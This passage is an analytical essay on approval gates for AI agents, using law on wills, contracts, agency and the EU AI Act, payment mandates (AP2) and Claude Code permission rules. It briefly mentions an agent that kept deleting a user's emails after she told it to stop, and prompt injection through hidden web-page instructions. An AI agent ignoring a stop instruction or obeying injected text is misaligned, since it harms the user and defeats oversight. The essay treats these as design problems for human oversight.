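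A credential of this kind proves a standing permission, but it doesn't prove that anybody approved this particular claim or that the person who gave the permission had the right to give it. *Law at the Speed of AI* calls this the legal attribution gap. Technical systems can establish that the software authorized an agent, but not who is legally responsible for the agent or whether anyone validly granted its authority. If company policy limits the finance manager to payments of €10,000, a flawless record of him approving a larger payment doesn't show that he was entitled to approve it.

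A regulator is likely to care more about the pattern of approvals than about any one payment. To judge whether the company's approvers can stop a bad action, an inspector would need information that a folder of signed approvals doesn't contain: how many requests the approvers handle in an hour, what they refuse and how they perform on planted errors.

### Is the approver there to take the blame?

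A more cynical explanation for this record-keeping is that companies put a person at the gate so that somebody else will be at fault. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) take this possibility seriously in *Humans in the Loop*. They identify nine reasons lawmakers might require a person to take part in an automated decision, and several have nothing to do with better decisions. The examples in the last column apply their list to approval gates.

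| Role | Purpose | Example at a gate |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Improve the system's decisions | Noticing a wrong account number |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it fails | Halting an agent that keeps deleting emails |
| Justificatory | Give reasons that make a decision acceptable | Explaining to a supplier why a payment is late |
| Dignitary | Respect the person whom the decision affects | Deciding personally whether to send a dismissal letter |
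| Accountability | Bear liability or blame | Being the name in the log |
| Stand-in | Show that somebody has done something about the risk | Approving because a policy calls for an approver |
| Friction | Slow the system down | Limiting how many payments go out in an hour |
| "Warm body" | Preserve a human job | Keeping a clerk to press the button |
| Interface | Link the system to its users | Passing a customer's question to the agent |

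One person can fill several of these roles. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many people now in such positions are mainly stand-ins, there to show that an organization has responded to a worry about automation, whether or not they can do anything useful.

Accountability can also exist in name only. Crootof and colleagues cite M.C. Elish and Tim Hwang's term "liability sponge" for a person who absorbs legal and moral responsibility for a failure. Elish's related term is the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, a person can absorb the blame, which protects the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator". This can also protect the people who designed, bought or deployed the system.

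The 2017 collision of the American destroyer USS John McCain, which killed ten sailors, is one example. The ship's new navigation system had been prone to errors, so the captain used it in manual mode. He didn't know that this removed several safeguards and let sailors at different stations transfer steering control without realizing it. The display showed which station was steering, but in type so small that neither helmsman noticed. The Navy charged the captain with homicide. According to Crootof and colleagues, nobody responsible for developing or deploying the system faced any known consequences, and the Navy later spent nearly half a billion dollars on a modified version.

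An approval log can produce the same result on a smaller scale. It records the finance manager's name but not the names of the people who designed the screen, gave the agent access to supplier records and set him a target of forty payments a day. An investigator who starts from the log will therefore start with him.

People at gates can do more than take blame. Michigan once used an automated system to accuse people of unemployment fraud. A later audit found errors in 93% of its accusations, compared with 44% where a person had reviewed the case. The reviewed cases may have differed in other ways, and 44% is still a dreadful rate, but the difference suggests that the reviewers prevented some false accusations.

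Making somebody answerable is also useful, because a person who must explain a decision has a reason to check it, and the victim of a mistake has somebody to ask. Crootof and colleagues accept that a person may legitimately bear responsibility if they have "the power, information, judgment, and time" to make the final decision.

The finance manager may lack all four. He has little power to refuse if his director complains about every late payment, and little information if the screen leaves out the change of account. Without training in invoice fraud, he may not know that a new account is a warning sign. With forty payments to approve, he has no time to call suppliers. If the company fixed these problems and he still approved without looking, it would be fair to hold him responsible.

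An approval record should include the decision and the conditions under which it was made: what the screen displayed, how many requests were waiting and whether the approver could postpone an answer. Approvers can then use the record to defend themselves if the company gave them no fair chance to review the request, but not if they were careless.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act makes part of this argument law, but only for high-risk AI systems, such as those used for remote biometric identification. It probably doesn't cover an agent that pays suppliers. According to the European Commission's official online text, *Article 14*, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, and the oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting.

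The people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for signs of failure;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output;
- stop it safely.

Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve each action. In some cases, an organization could comply by monitoring a system and keeping a stop button available. But a stop button is useless once an irreversible action has run, so effective oversight of such an action would probably need something like an approval gate.

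The rule's closest equivalent to an approval gate covers remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Before an organization acts on a match, at least two competent people must verify it separately. This requirement does not apply in policing, migration, border control and asylum where the law considers it disproportionate.

Organizations that use high-risk systems have a separate duty to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, under the provision in SpringLex's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* (2024). Articles 14 and 26 together cover most of what Crootof and colleagues consider necessary for fair responsibility. Article 26 covers power through its authority requirement and judgment through its competence and training requirements, while Article 14 covers information. Neither article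 mentions time, although an approver could argue that "support" includes a manageable workload.

None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law of July 2026, starts them on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. It does not change Article 14. Systems already on the market by the relevant date must comply only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

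## Marking intent: turning an agent's proposal into the principal's decision

A good record can prove that the finance manager clicked "Approve". The click also has to turn the agent's suggestion into the company's decision, which is close to what Fuller called channeling.

Agents write many drafts that nobody uses. An agent asked to deal with the €18,400 invoice might draft a full payment, a smaller payment now with the rest next month, and an email asking the supplier for more time, all of which could be ready to send. Whatever shows which one the company has adopted must come from outside the agent's output, because the agent could write "The company has approved this payment" itself.

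### Acts performed with words

J. L. Austin, whose work Hirsch used to explain finality, used the term "performatives" for words that perform an act, such as "I name this ship" when an official says it and breaks a bottle on the bow. In *How to Do Things with Words* (1962), he explained how performatives can fail. There must be an accepted procedure, and the right person must carry it out correctly and completely in the right circumstances. If any of these conditions is not met, the act misfires, so a passer-by who grabs the bottle and shouts a name has not named the ship.

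Austin treated insincerity differently. Someone who says "I promise" without meaning to keep it has abused the procedure but still made a promise.

Approving an agent's action works much the same way. The software provides the procedure, company policy determines who may use it, and the approver has to click on the right request. If a visitor clicks "Approve" on the finance manager's computer, the company has not decided anything, even though the software will release the payment.

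A thoughtless click is more like the insincere promise. The finance manager did not think as he was supposed to, but he still gave his approval. Likewise, a bidder who raises her hand in excitement at an auction has made a bid. Other people can't see how carefully she thought, so they couldn't rely on any bid if bids counted only when the bidder had thought enough. A gate can therefore mark people's decisions even when it fails to make them think.

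An approval is evidence of intent only if the approver would sometimes withhold it. If an approver accepts every proposal without reading it, each click shows only that the agent proposed something. The approver's real decision was to let the agent carry out whatever it proposed, and the clicks add little to that.

### Slips and unclear buttons

Austin also noted that people do things by accident or under duress, and that we then hesitate to say simply that they did them. Several kinds of mistake can lie behind an approval, and they have different effects:

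- The finance manager is typing an email when the approval box appears. He presses Enter to start a new line, and the computer treats this as "Approve". He has not decided anything.
- He means to approve the next request in the list but clicks on this one. He has decided to make a payment, but not this payment.
- He believes that the fraudster's account belongs to the supplier and approves the payment. He has made a decision, although a bad one.

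The thoughtless approver differs from the first two managers because he meant to press this button for this request.

The meaning of a button can also be unclear. In some companies, approving an invoice means confirming that the goods arrived and the price is right, and somebody else releases the money. A manager who has just joined from such a company may click "Approve" and expect a colleague to review the payment later. In Claude Code, an approver may type "yes, but check the address first", but the software acts as if the yes were unconditional.

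The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law that every US state except New York has adopted, provides a useful test for such cases. Under the Massachusetts General Court's *Section 14*, the state's version of the UETA rule on automated contracts, a person dealing with software can form a contract by doing something they are "free to refuse" to do, if they know or have "reason to know" that it will make the software complete the transaction.

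An action passes this test if the person had reason to know what it would do, even if they didn't think about the decision. A reflexive click passes if the button's effect was obvious. Pressing Enter in the middle of an email fails because the manager had no reason to know it would release a payment. For the manager from the other company, the result may depend on the label. "Pay €18,400 now" gives him reason to know what will happen, but "Approve" may not.

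The rule concerns contracts, so it doesn't directly govern an employee who approves a request from the company's own agent. It is still a good standard for a gate, and designers can meet it more easily than they can get people to think before approving. They can label the button with the action's effect, prevent the Enter key from triggering it, and ignore anything typed in the first second after the box appears.

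### Contracts that nobody reviewed

The law does not always require a person to mark each decision. Section 14 also allows the electronic agents of two parties to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what the agents did or the terms they reached. A company's purchasing agent could agree a price with a supplier's sales agent, and both companies could be bound before anyone at either had seen the terms.

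The law firm Proskauer explains that UETA defines an electronic agent broadly, as an automated means of starting or responding to a transaction without a person's review. AI agents arguably fit this definition, although UETA's drafters had simpler programs in mind. According to the official comment on section 14, the necessary intention comes from "the programming and use of the machine". On this view, the company expresses its intention when it puts the agent to work and doesn't have to do so again for each purchase.

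That explanation is convincing for a vending machine, whose owner knows exactly what it will do when somebody inserts a coin, but less so for an AI agent. Proskauer points out that the developer and the user may want different things. For example, a developer could build an agent that favors a preferred seller over the one with the best price. An agent can also misread a request that a person would understand. In one of Proskauer's examples, a user asks for two boxes of "101 Dalmatians" dog food and the agent orders 101 two-packs of food for Dalmatians, which neither the developer nor the user intended.

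The user may have to pay for the order anyway. The seller received an ordinary order and could not have known what the user had typed. Somebody has to bear the loss, and there is a case for making it the user, who put the agent to work. But holding the user responsible for the order doesn't show that the user decided to buy 101 two-packs.

This rule has limits. UETA applies only when both parties have agreed to deal electronically, and it leaves the terms of the contract to other law. The federal E-SIGN Act also requires that the agent's action be "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Still, a company that lets its agent buy things without approval can't assume it can back out of purchases it dislikes. An approval gate lets the company decide before it is bound.

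### A chance to correct the mistake

UETA is more lenient about mistakes. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* explains that section 10 may allow an individual to cancel an automated transaction if the software gave no opportunity to prevent or correct an error, even one the individual made. A company can't remove this right in its terms of service.

Suppose a shopper wants one coffee machine but types 11. If the shop's software accepts the order immediately, she can cancel it as long as she tells the shop promptly and returns the machines unused. If the software first shows "11 coffee machines, $2,200" and offers a button to change the order, she probably loses the right to cancel.

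A confirmation step therefore gives the shopper a chance to notice the extra digit and gives the shop a contract that is harder to cancel. The Future of Privacy Forum recommends confirmation prompts, alerts and purchase limits for this reason, and sees the rule as one reason many shopping agents still aren't fully autonomous.

The step has to reveal the error to give the shopper a real chance to correct it. "Are you sure?" would not help her, since she is sure that she wants a coffee machine. With an agent, the most likely error is a misunderstanding, so the prompt should show the request beside the agent's interpretation: "You asked for two boxes. This order is for 101 two-packs." The second button should also be in a different place from the first, or a double click will press both.

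It is less clear how section 10 treats mistakes by the user's own agent. The rule protects a person who makes a mistake while dealing with another party's software, and the user did not make the mistake in the dog food order. Proskauer thinks section 10 may still be relevant to misunderstood prompts, depending on the circumstances and on any error-catching procedure the parties had agreed on. If the section doesn't apply, the contract and the general law of mistake govern.

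A right to cancel, such as a cooling-off period, is of little use after an irreversible action takes effect, so a gate has to allow correction beforehand. For example, it could hold an approved payment for ten minutes and show a "Cancel" button. People often notice immediately when they have pressed the wrong button, so a short delay would let them correct many of these mistakes, but it would not help a manager who still believes that the account is genuine.

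### When the intent is clear but the approval is defective

The law of wills has two rules for cases where everybody knows what a person wanted but the person did not express it in the required way. Under strict compliance, the traditional rule, any defect in form makes the will invalid. Under the harmless error rule, as Glover describes it, a court may accept a defective will if there is clear and convincing evidence that the person intended it to be legally effective.

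Strict compliance can defeat a signer's intent. Vasil and Hellen Pavlinko each wanted to leave everything to the other, and then to Hellen's brother, but they signed each other's wills by mistake. The Pennsylvania court ruled on what Vasil had done rather than what he had intended, because it feared that exceptions would make fraud easier. The signing was what Austin calls a misfire, and the brother lost the inheritance.

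Glover argues that reformers have focused on the purpose of the forms and paid too little attention to the separate purposes of enforcing them strictly. The same distinction is useful for gates, because a company that knows why it wants an approval button must still decide what happens when somebody fails to use it properly.

Suppose the finance manager writes in the company chat, "Yes, pay that invoice, I rang them," but never presses "Approve". Or suppose he approves the payment, and the agent then corrects a spelling mistake in the reference, so the payment no longer matches the one he approved. In both cases the software should refuse to pay and ask him again, even though a sensible colleague would know what he wanted.

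Asking the manager again takes little effort, and the software is poorly equipped to weigh the evidence itself. A court can hear witnesses and take months to decide, but a gate would have to rely on a model to infer the manager's wishes, perhaps from messages that an attacker or the agent itself had written. Forging a chat message is much easier than pressing a button on the manager's phone. The Pennsylvania court's fear of fraud is reasonable here, even though it seems excessive for a couple whose wishes nobody disputed.

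Harmless error is a better rule for people who review an action afterwards. If the colleague released the payment without proper approval, the chat message is good evidence that the manager wanted it, and the company has little reason to treat the colleague as a thief. The law of agency, which governs people who act for others, also lets a principal adopt an unauthorized act afterwards, which is called ratification. Ratification can settle who is responsible for the payment, but it can't recover the money.

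A refusal should not need any particular form. When Summer Yue sent her agent messages telling it to stop deleting emails, her meaning was clear, and it should not have mattered whether she used the right button. A mistaken stop usually causes only a delay, which is less serious than the data loss a mistaken deletion may cause. The law of wills similarly lets people generally revoke a will by tearing it up, without witnesses. The software should still stop at a safe point, because halting halfway through a database change could also do damage.

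Urgent actions are harder to handle, because waiting for proper approval may also cause an irreversible loss. The company should name a substitute approver in advance for these cases, which is safer than letting the agent infer from a chat message that the manager would have agreed.

### What an agent may do without asking

Nobody wants to approve every action, so principals also give authority in advance. The law of agency has dealt with this for centuries. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) quotes the definition of agency in the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law. Under that definition, a principal agrees that an agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent consents. The principal therefore keeps a right of control after giving authority.

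Lawyers distinguish between the authority a principal has actually given and the authority outsiders reasonably believe it has given. A company may privately tell its buyer to spend no more than €10,000. If the company has led a supplier to think the buyer can spend more, it may still have to pay for a €15,000 order.

Calling software an agent doesn't make it one in this legal sense. As Proskauer notes, software isn't a legal person and can't be held liable. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) therefore use agency law to identify harms and look to software engineering for ways to prevent them. For example, a human buyer who exceeds a spending limit may be fired or sued, but with an AI agent, the payment service can refuse to process anything above the limit.

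This is an advantage over human agents, but it requires limits that software can check. Kolt gives the example of a user who tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months, starting with $100,000. The user doesn't specify whether the agent may use any platform, what it must not do to make the money, or when it should ask for consent. An experienced employee could fill many of these gaps from knowledge of the employer and the trade. An AI agent might fill them well too, but the user has not decided those questions, so the payment service has no limits to enforce.

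South and colleagues apply the same idea to travel bookings. They propose that a booking service store the user's credit card and enforce a spending limit, instead of relying on the model to stay within budget. They also suggest separate credentials for work and private life, so that an agent can't use information from work documents to fill in a personal form.

Such credentials could also reduce disputes over how much authority an agent appeared to have, because a supplier that could read a €10,000 limit could hardly claim it thought the limit was higher.

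### Signed mandates for payments

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) applies these ideas to shopping. Google created it and donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open standards. According to the alliance, its payments working group, chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa, is using AP2 and a related Mastercard design as a starting point.

The current version, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, uses signed digital documents called mandates. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate covers how it may pay. Either kind can be open, which sets limits on a future purchase, or closed, which authorizes one exact purchase.

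If the user is present, the software shows her the final order and she signs closed mandates for it. This is an ordinary approval gate with binding. If she wants to leave the agent to it, she signs open mandates in advance. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a user who wants a pair of shoes when the price drops below $100. The purchase would then work roughly as follows:

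1. The agent tells the user what it thinks she wants and drafts mandates that name the shoes, the shop, the highest price and an expiry time. The mandates also identify the agent's own key, so that no other agent can use them.
2. A "trusted surface", which is a screen run by ordinary software without a language model, displays the mandates. The user confirms them, for example with her fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs them.
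3. When the price drops, the agent puts together an order, and the shop signs the details.
4. The agent signs closed mandates for this order with its own key. It sends them, together with the open mandates, to the shop and to the company that provides the user's payment details.
5. Both check the signatures and compare the order with the user's limits. If the order fits, the payment goes ahead, and the agent receives signed receipts.

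The user can set many kinds of limit, including a range of dates, a total budget and a maximum number of monthly payments. She can also accept alternatives, so a mandate for one pair of shoes in red or blue would let the agent buy either pair but not both. If the shop doesn't recognize a limit, it must treat the order as failing that limit. It can then ask for the user to come back and approve the exact order.

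AP2 assumes that developers can't prevent prompt injection, so it treats every language model as a potential attacker. A hidden instruction on a web page might make the agent choose a worse product, but the shop and the payment provider should still reject an order that breaks the user's limits.

The design still has weak points. The agent drafts the mandates, so a user who signs without reading them may adopt the agent's misunderstanding. Some wishes are also hard to express as limits. In the documentation's second example, a user wants two concert tickets near the main stage for no more than $1,000. Software can easily check the price, but unless the mandate lists the acceptable tickets, the model will decide what counts as "near the main stage."

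Another weakness is that AP2 relies largely on a protected part of the agent's own software to enforce its limit on reusing an open mandate. The agent must not use the same mandate for a second order until it has received a receipt rejecting the first. Payment companies may reject overlapping orders, but AP2 does not require them to.

Expiry limits the damage from such failures. AP2 recommends the shortest period that lets the agent finish the task. In a sample transaction, the user gives the agent an hour to buy one pair of limited-edition sneakers from one shop for up to $200, and the agent buys them for $199.

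AP2 offers less to a user who changes her mind. It recommends that shopping agents provide a way to manage active mandates, but it doesn't specify how a shop would learn that she has withdrawn one. If she cancels the task and the agent fails to register this, a signed mandate could still look valid to the shop. A short expiry is therefore important for a mandate that allows an irreversible purchase.

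Card companies are working on the same problem. EMVCo, which manages the technical specifications for chip cards, has released a draft framework for card payments by agents. According to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), merchants, card issuers and payment networks do not routinely exchange information about what a consumer has authorized an agent to do. The framework is meant to give them access to that information.

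### Rules that allow any code

Permissions in coding tools tend to be much broader. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting some shell commands run without approval. (A shell is the text interface through which users and agents run programs.) About 5% had allowed every shell command, and another 43% had allowed an interpreter such as Python or Node.

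An interpreter runs other programs, so a rule that allows every Python command lets the agent run any code it can write in Python, including code that deletes files. If the percentages refer to all active users, as the wording suggests, about 97% of the people who had written a rule had in effect allowed everything. The share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

The difference from a mandate for shoes is considerable:

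| | AP2 mandate for shoes | Claude Code rule for Python |
|---|---|---|
| What it permits | One pair of named shoes from a named shop | Any program written in Python |
| Largest direct loss | $100 | Whatever the user's account can reach, unless a sandbox restricts it |
| Expiry | A time stated in the mandate | None; the rule lasts until somebody removes it |
| Who checks the limits | The shop and the payment provider | Claude Code |

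Carelessness is only part of the explanation. A purchase has a price, a seller and a product, and software can check each against a limit. A program's effects are much harder to describe in advance. A developer who wants an agent to run and test Python scripts all afternoon has no convenient way to write "anything that doesn't harm my project" as a rule.

Like the rule for `devbox run`, a rule for Python is broad but easy to mistake for a narrow one. Anthropic's auto mode suspends such broad rules while it is running, and its classifier checks the commands instead. The rules stay in the user's settings and apply again if the user switches to another mode.

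### When permission in advance decides the particular act

The person who signs a mandate for the shoes has decided to buy them. She doesn't know the day or the exact price, but she has agreed to any within her limits. When the agent places the order, it carries out her decision.

A developer who allows every Python command has made a different kind of decision. If the agent deletes the project's database with a Python script, the developer did permit the command and may have to accept responsibility. But he only decided to trust the agent with Python, probably for some quite different purpose, and never decided to delete the database.

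A useful test is to imagine showing the principal the exact action just before it runs. The permission already expressed a decision about that action if the principal would recognize it as what they had asked for, but not if they would be surprised that the permission covered it. The shoes pass this test and the deletion fails it. The concert tickets could pass or fail, depending on how precisely the mandate describes the seats.

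Software can't run this test because it can't detect what would surprise the user, but it can apply some rules that approximate the test. Permission for an irreversible action should name the details that would cause harm if they were wrong, such as the recipient, the amount or the database. It should expire before circumstances are likely to change. The principal should be able to withdraw it, with immediate effect, in the system that checks it. Any action outside these limits should go back to the gate.

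Suppose the finance manager is tired of approving the same supplier's invoices every month. He could sign a standing permission for one payment a month of up to €20,000, valid until the end of the year. If the permission names only the supplier, it covers the €18,400 payment to the fraudster's account, although nobody at the company has decided to pay that account. If it also names the account that the company has used for six years, the payment falls outside the permission and the agent has to ask for approval.

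## What happened to each function when wills and signatures went electronic

We can compare paper and electronic versions of signatures and wills, but not of the finance manager's click, because approval gates have never existed on paper. Over the past 25 years, lawmakers have had to decide which formalities still work on a screen, and they generally accepted electronic contracts long before electronic wills.

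### Why contracts moved first

UETA, the American model law whose rules let software form contracts, also makes electronic signatures valid in business dealings. Its drafters explained that it doesn't apply to wills because it covers dealings between two or more people, and a person makes a will alone.

This difference affects proof. Two companies that sign a contract each keep a copy, usually start performing it soon, and can both give evidence if they disagree. A court may not examine a will until decades after it was signed, when the person who made it is dead. The Law Commission adds that people who forge wills are usually relatives, friends or carers. They have to imitate a signature to forge a paper will, but may only need a passcode they already know to forge an electronic one.

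Still, lawmakers have not applied this reasoning consistently. *Uniform Electronic Wills Act* (Tucker, 2019) reproduces an introduction in which the drafters of a later model law point out that UETA covers powers of attorney and trusts set up during life. Banta (2020) observes in *Electronic Wills and Digital Assets* that more American wealth passes at death through trusts, life insurance and retirement accounts than through wills, and that much of this is already electronic. Someone can use a website to choose who inherits a large retirement account, but need two witnesses for a will that leaves a friend a piece of furniture.

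The insurer or pension company does part of what the witnesses would have done. It checks the customer's login and keeps the form where the family can't alter it, but it doesn't check whether the customer thought about the choice.

Proving an approval is more like proving a contract than proving a will, because the approver is normally alive to give evidence. But deliberation matters more at an approval gate than in making a will, because a person can revoke a careless will but can't take back a settled payment.

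### A tablet and a phone

Some American courts had to deal with electronic wills before their legislatures did. In 2013 an Ohio court accepted a will that Javier Castro had dictated to his brother, who wrote it on a tablet with a stylus. Castro and two witnesses, all in the same room, signed on the tablet. The judge only had to decide whether words on a tablet count as writing.

In a harder Michigan case from 2018, Duane Horton, aged 21, had typed a note on his phone shortly before his death. The note gave instructions about his property and ended with his name, but nobody had witnessed it. He had also left a handwritten journal entry explaining where to find the note. The courts considered the note's text and the circumstances, and accepted it as a will under the harmless error rule.

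Castro's will was on a screen instead of paper, but he kept the witnessed ceremony. Horton had no ceremony, so judges had to decide from other evidence whether he had written the note and meant it to be final. Losing the witnesses mattered much more than moving from paper to a screen. A gate's designers should likewise focus more on which steps disappear when an approval becomes electronic than on the screen itself.

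### The Uniform Electronic Wills Act

In July 2019 the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for American states, approved the Uniform Electronic Wills Act. The drafters wanted to let people make wills electronically without losing the protections of paper, and they wanted an uncontested will to be valid without a court hearing. They also wanted to avoid writing any one company's business model into the law.

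The drafters set out to preserve four functions, which they took from Langbein, but their introduction does not assign each requirement to a function. The most natural match is this:

| Requirement | Functions it mainly serves | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The will is readable as text when the maker signs it | Evidence | Somebody changes the file later |
| The maker signs, if necessary with an electronic symbol or process | Marking intent; evidence of identity | Somebody else uses the maker's device |
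| Two witnesses also sign, after watching in person or, where the state allows it, by video | Protection; evidence | Somebody outside the camera's view is applying pressure |

Deliberation is missing from the middle column. The drafters list a "ritual (cautionary)" function, but they define it as the maker having serious intent and the document being final, which is mostly marking intent. None of the three requirements exists mainly to make a person stop and think, although finding two witnesses takes some effort. Video calls are allowed because they reduce that effort.

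The act also has no special rule about where to keep the will. According to Banta, the draft would have accepted a word-processing file, an email or even a text message. States can add protections against tampering, and Nevada had already tried a stricter approach by requiring particular software. Hall, Cockburn and colleagues report in *Risks, Benefits, Opportunities, and Electronic Formalities in the Law of Wills* (2025) that the cost of this technology was a key reason for the low uptake there. Nevada has allowed electronic wills since 2001, but Crawford found in *Blockchain Wills* (2020) that its courts had very little experience with them.

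By 2025, nine jurisdictions had adopted the uniform act, including Colorado, Washington and the District of Columbia. Another five states, including Nevada, had their own laws.

### The Law Commission's reliable system

The Law Commission of England and Wales took a middle course in May 2025. Under its proposal, an electronic will would have to meet every requirement for a paper will: writing, a signature, an intention that the will should take effect, and two witnesses who are present together and sign. The witnesses could attend by video. The maker would also have to use a "reliable system", which must do three things:

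- link each signature to the person who made it, at the time of signing;
- identify the will so that people can distinguish it from any copies;
- protect the will against alteration or destruction by anyone except its maker or a person the maker has authorized.

Paper performs the last two tasks fairly well without a special rule, because there is usually one signed original and crossing out a line leaves a mark. Every copy of a computer file is identical, so none is naturally the original, and a changed file can look exactly like an unchanged one. The reliable system therefore has to recreate properties that lawmakers in 1837 could assume paper had.

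The law firm Sinclair Gibson explains that the Law Commission would not prescribe a technology. A blockchain (a shared record that no single participant can secretly rewrite) or a law firm's document software might qualify, but a home computer or a personal cloud account would not. Patterson (2026), in *Electronic Wills after Modernising Wills Law*, adds that a typed name or a pasted image of a signature would also fail. Patterson thinks the proposal specifies infrastructure that doesn't yet exist.

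Most approval logs don't meet this standard. A gate that writes a username to an ordinary log file would not reliably do any of the three tasks. A gate would come close to doing all three if it required a fingerprint, tied the approval to one payment and stored the record where the agent can't access it.

The reliable system protects against forgery and tampering but not against pressure. If a carer stands over a sick man while he signs, the system offers no protection, because the right person did sign the right file. To address this danger, the Law Commission separately proposes letting courts infer undue influence when there are reasonable grounds to suspect it. The person relying on the will would then have to show that it reflected the maker's own wishes. The Commission also wants courts to be able to accept a defective will, or even a recording, if the person's settled intentions are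 clear.

### How the government has responded

The Law Commission's *Modernising Wills Law Volume II* (2025) contains a draft bill for a new Wills Act, but the government has not introduced it. On the day of publication, Sackman, the minister for courts and legal services, welcomed the proposals in *Government response to the Law Commission report Making a Will* but did not commit to any of them. The government was supposed to give an interim response within six months and a full one within a year.

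The full response is now more than six months late. Sackman told Parliament on 30 June that the government would respond "in due course" (Hansard, *Modernising Wills*, 2026). In late October a House of Lords committee complained about the delay. Its chair, Lord Foster of Bath, objected that people can use electronic signatures to build up an estate but not "to bequeath one" (Rose, *Peers pressure government over electronic wills inaction*, 2026).

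Sackman's reply was warmer than her earlier statements. According to *Minister drops major hint on allowing electronic wills* (Rose, 2026), she wrote in November that electronic wills could be more convenient and reduce the risk of loss. She said work was "actively progressing" but gave no date. She also wanted safeguards to protect vulnerable people and the authenticity of the documents.

### Banta and Crawford

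Banta and Crawford, both American law professors, support electronic wills for different reasons. Banta argues that an electronic will can perform all four traditional functions, perhaps better than paper. Crawford argues that the traditional forms had already stopped performing them, so little would be lost by switching to electronic wills.

For evidence, Banta relies on metadata, the record software keeps of when somebody changed a file. An ordinary person would find it difficult to alter metadata without leaving traces, so it can help expose a clumsy forger, but it may show only that somebody used the maker's account. If a son logs in with his mother's password and changes her will while she is alive, the file may record the same history as if she had done it. Banta's stronger example is a Nevada rule under which a qualified custodian stores the will and has to prove that nobody tampered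 with it.

Banta doubts that witnesses do much to protect testators, since courts rarely overturn wills for fraud. Biometric checks could confirm identity, and professional witnesses on a video call could learn what to look for. But the low number of fraud cases could mean either that witnesses are unnecessary or that they deter fraud, and some frauds never come to light.

Banta's case is weakest on deliberation. She argues that people are comfortable with online transactions, such as filing a tax return, and understand that these have consequences. This shows that a click can mark a decision, but not that people think before they click, and comfort may even make them think less. Her suggestion of a video will is more convincing, since it is hard to talk to a camera about your own death without noticing that the occasion is serious.

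Crawford starts by noting that American law already allows many exceptions to the formal requirements for wills. The Uniform Probate Code, a model law on wills and estates, lets a notary replace the witnesses. It also accepts handwritten wills without witnesses, and its harmless error rule can excuse missing witnesses and perhaps even a missing signature. Crawford reasons that if courts can do without each of these formalities, the law can't be strongly committed to what they are supposed to achieve.

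Crawford's *Wills Formalities in the Twenty-First Century* had gone further a year earlier, arguing that the forms never served their purposes adequately. One example is Charles Groffman, who asked two guests at his home to witness his will. Because they signed separately instead of together, the English judge had to reject the will, despite being satisfied that it expressed Groffman's intentions. The article also finds no evidence that formalities have reduced litigation.

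These are good objections to strict enforcement, but they don't show that the forms are useless. When a court excuses a missing witness in one unusual case, thousands of ordinary signings still have witnesses. Even under the harmless error rule, somebody has to prove by other means what the form would have shown. Groffman's case shows that requiring a form can defeat a real decision, but we can learn little from it about how many hasty or forged wills the same form prevented.

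Crawford's own standard is authenticity, meaning that the person executed this document and intended it to be their will. In effect, this standard still requires evidence and a mark of intent, but it no longer relies on formalities to make people think. Protection against pressure would come mainly from other rules, such as those on undue influence.

Crawford and Banta therefore disagree about whether a form can do anything beyond authentication. If Crawford is right, designers of approval gates should concentrate on proving who approved what, and rely on something else to produce careful decisions. A well-designed screen can do both if Banta is right.

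### Does signing on a screen make people less careful?

The Law Commission agrees with Banta that an electronic will can lead the person making it to think carefully. Psychologists have come close to testing this by comparing electronic and handwritten signatures.

In a series of experiments reported in *What's in a Name?* (2015), Eileen Chou gave people a chance to gain by cheating, and those who signed electronically were more dishonest than those who signed by hand. Chou attributes the difference to people feeling more personally present in a document they sign by hand. In *Paperless and Soulless*, published the same year, Chou found that readers also felt less of the signer's presence in an electronically signed document and accepted it less readily.

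These results suggest that something is lost when people sign on a screen, but they don't measure deliberation, because someone can report a figure honestly without thinking hard about it. Both papers also come from one researcher, and other research on signatures and honesty has a poor record.

The best-known finding in that field was that people report more honestly if they sign a form at the top, before filling it in, than if they sign at the bottom. Lisa Shu and colleagues published it in 2012, and several government agencies changed their forms as a result. In 2020 Ariella Kristal and colleagues, including the original researchers, found no effect in five related experiments with 4,559 people, or in a close repetition of one original experiment with 1,235. The next year, outside investigators found strong evidence that somebody had fabricated the data in the original field study, which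 used mileage reports from an insurance company's customers. The journal then retracted the 2012 paper.

The retraction concerned the position of a signature, so it doesn't refute Chou's comparison of pen and screen, but it removes the evidence for a tempting design in which an approver ticks "I will review this request carefully" before seeing the request.

Studies of online terms show more clearly what people do before they agree. In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014), Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in every 1,000 shoppers opened the license agreement, and most of those read only a small part of it. The visitors were browsing normally and had no reason to change their behavior for a researcher.

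For *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2018), Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 students to join an invented social network that required them to agree to its terms. About three quarters skipped the privacy policy by choosing a quick way to sign up. The terms of service included a clause giving up the user's first-born child, and 98% of the students failed to notice such clauses.

A link to further details will help very few approvers, so the important fact needs to be on the approval screen itself. The figure of one reader in 500 doesn't carry over to approval prompts, though. Terms of service are long, nobody can negotiate them, and a shopper who ignores them rarely suffers, so skipping them is often sensible. A payment request may be only four lines long, and the finance manager can refuse it.

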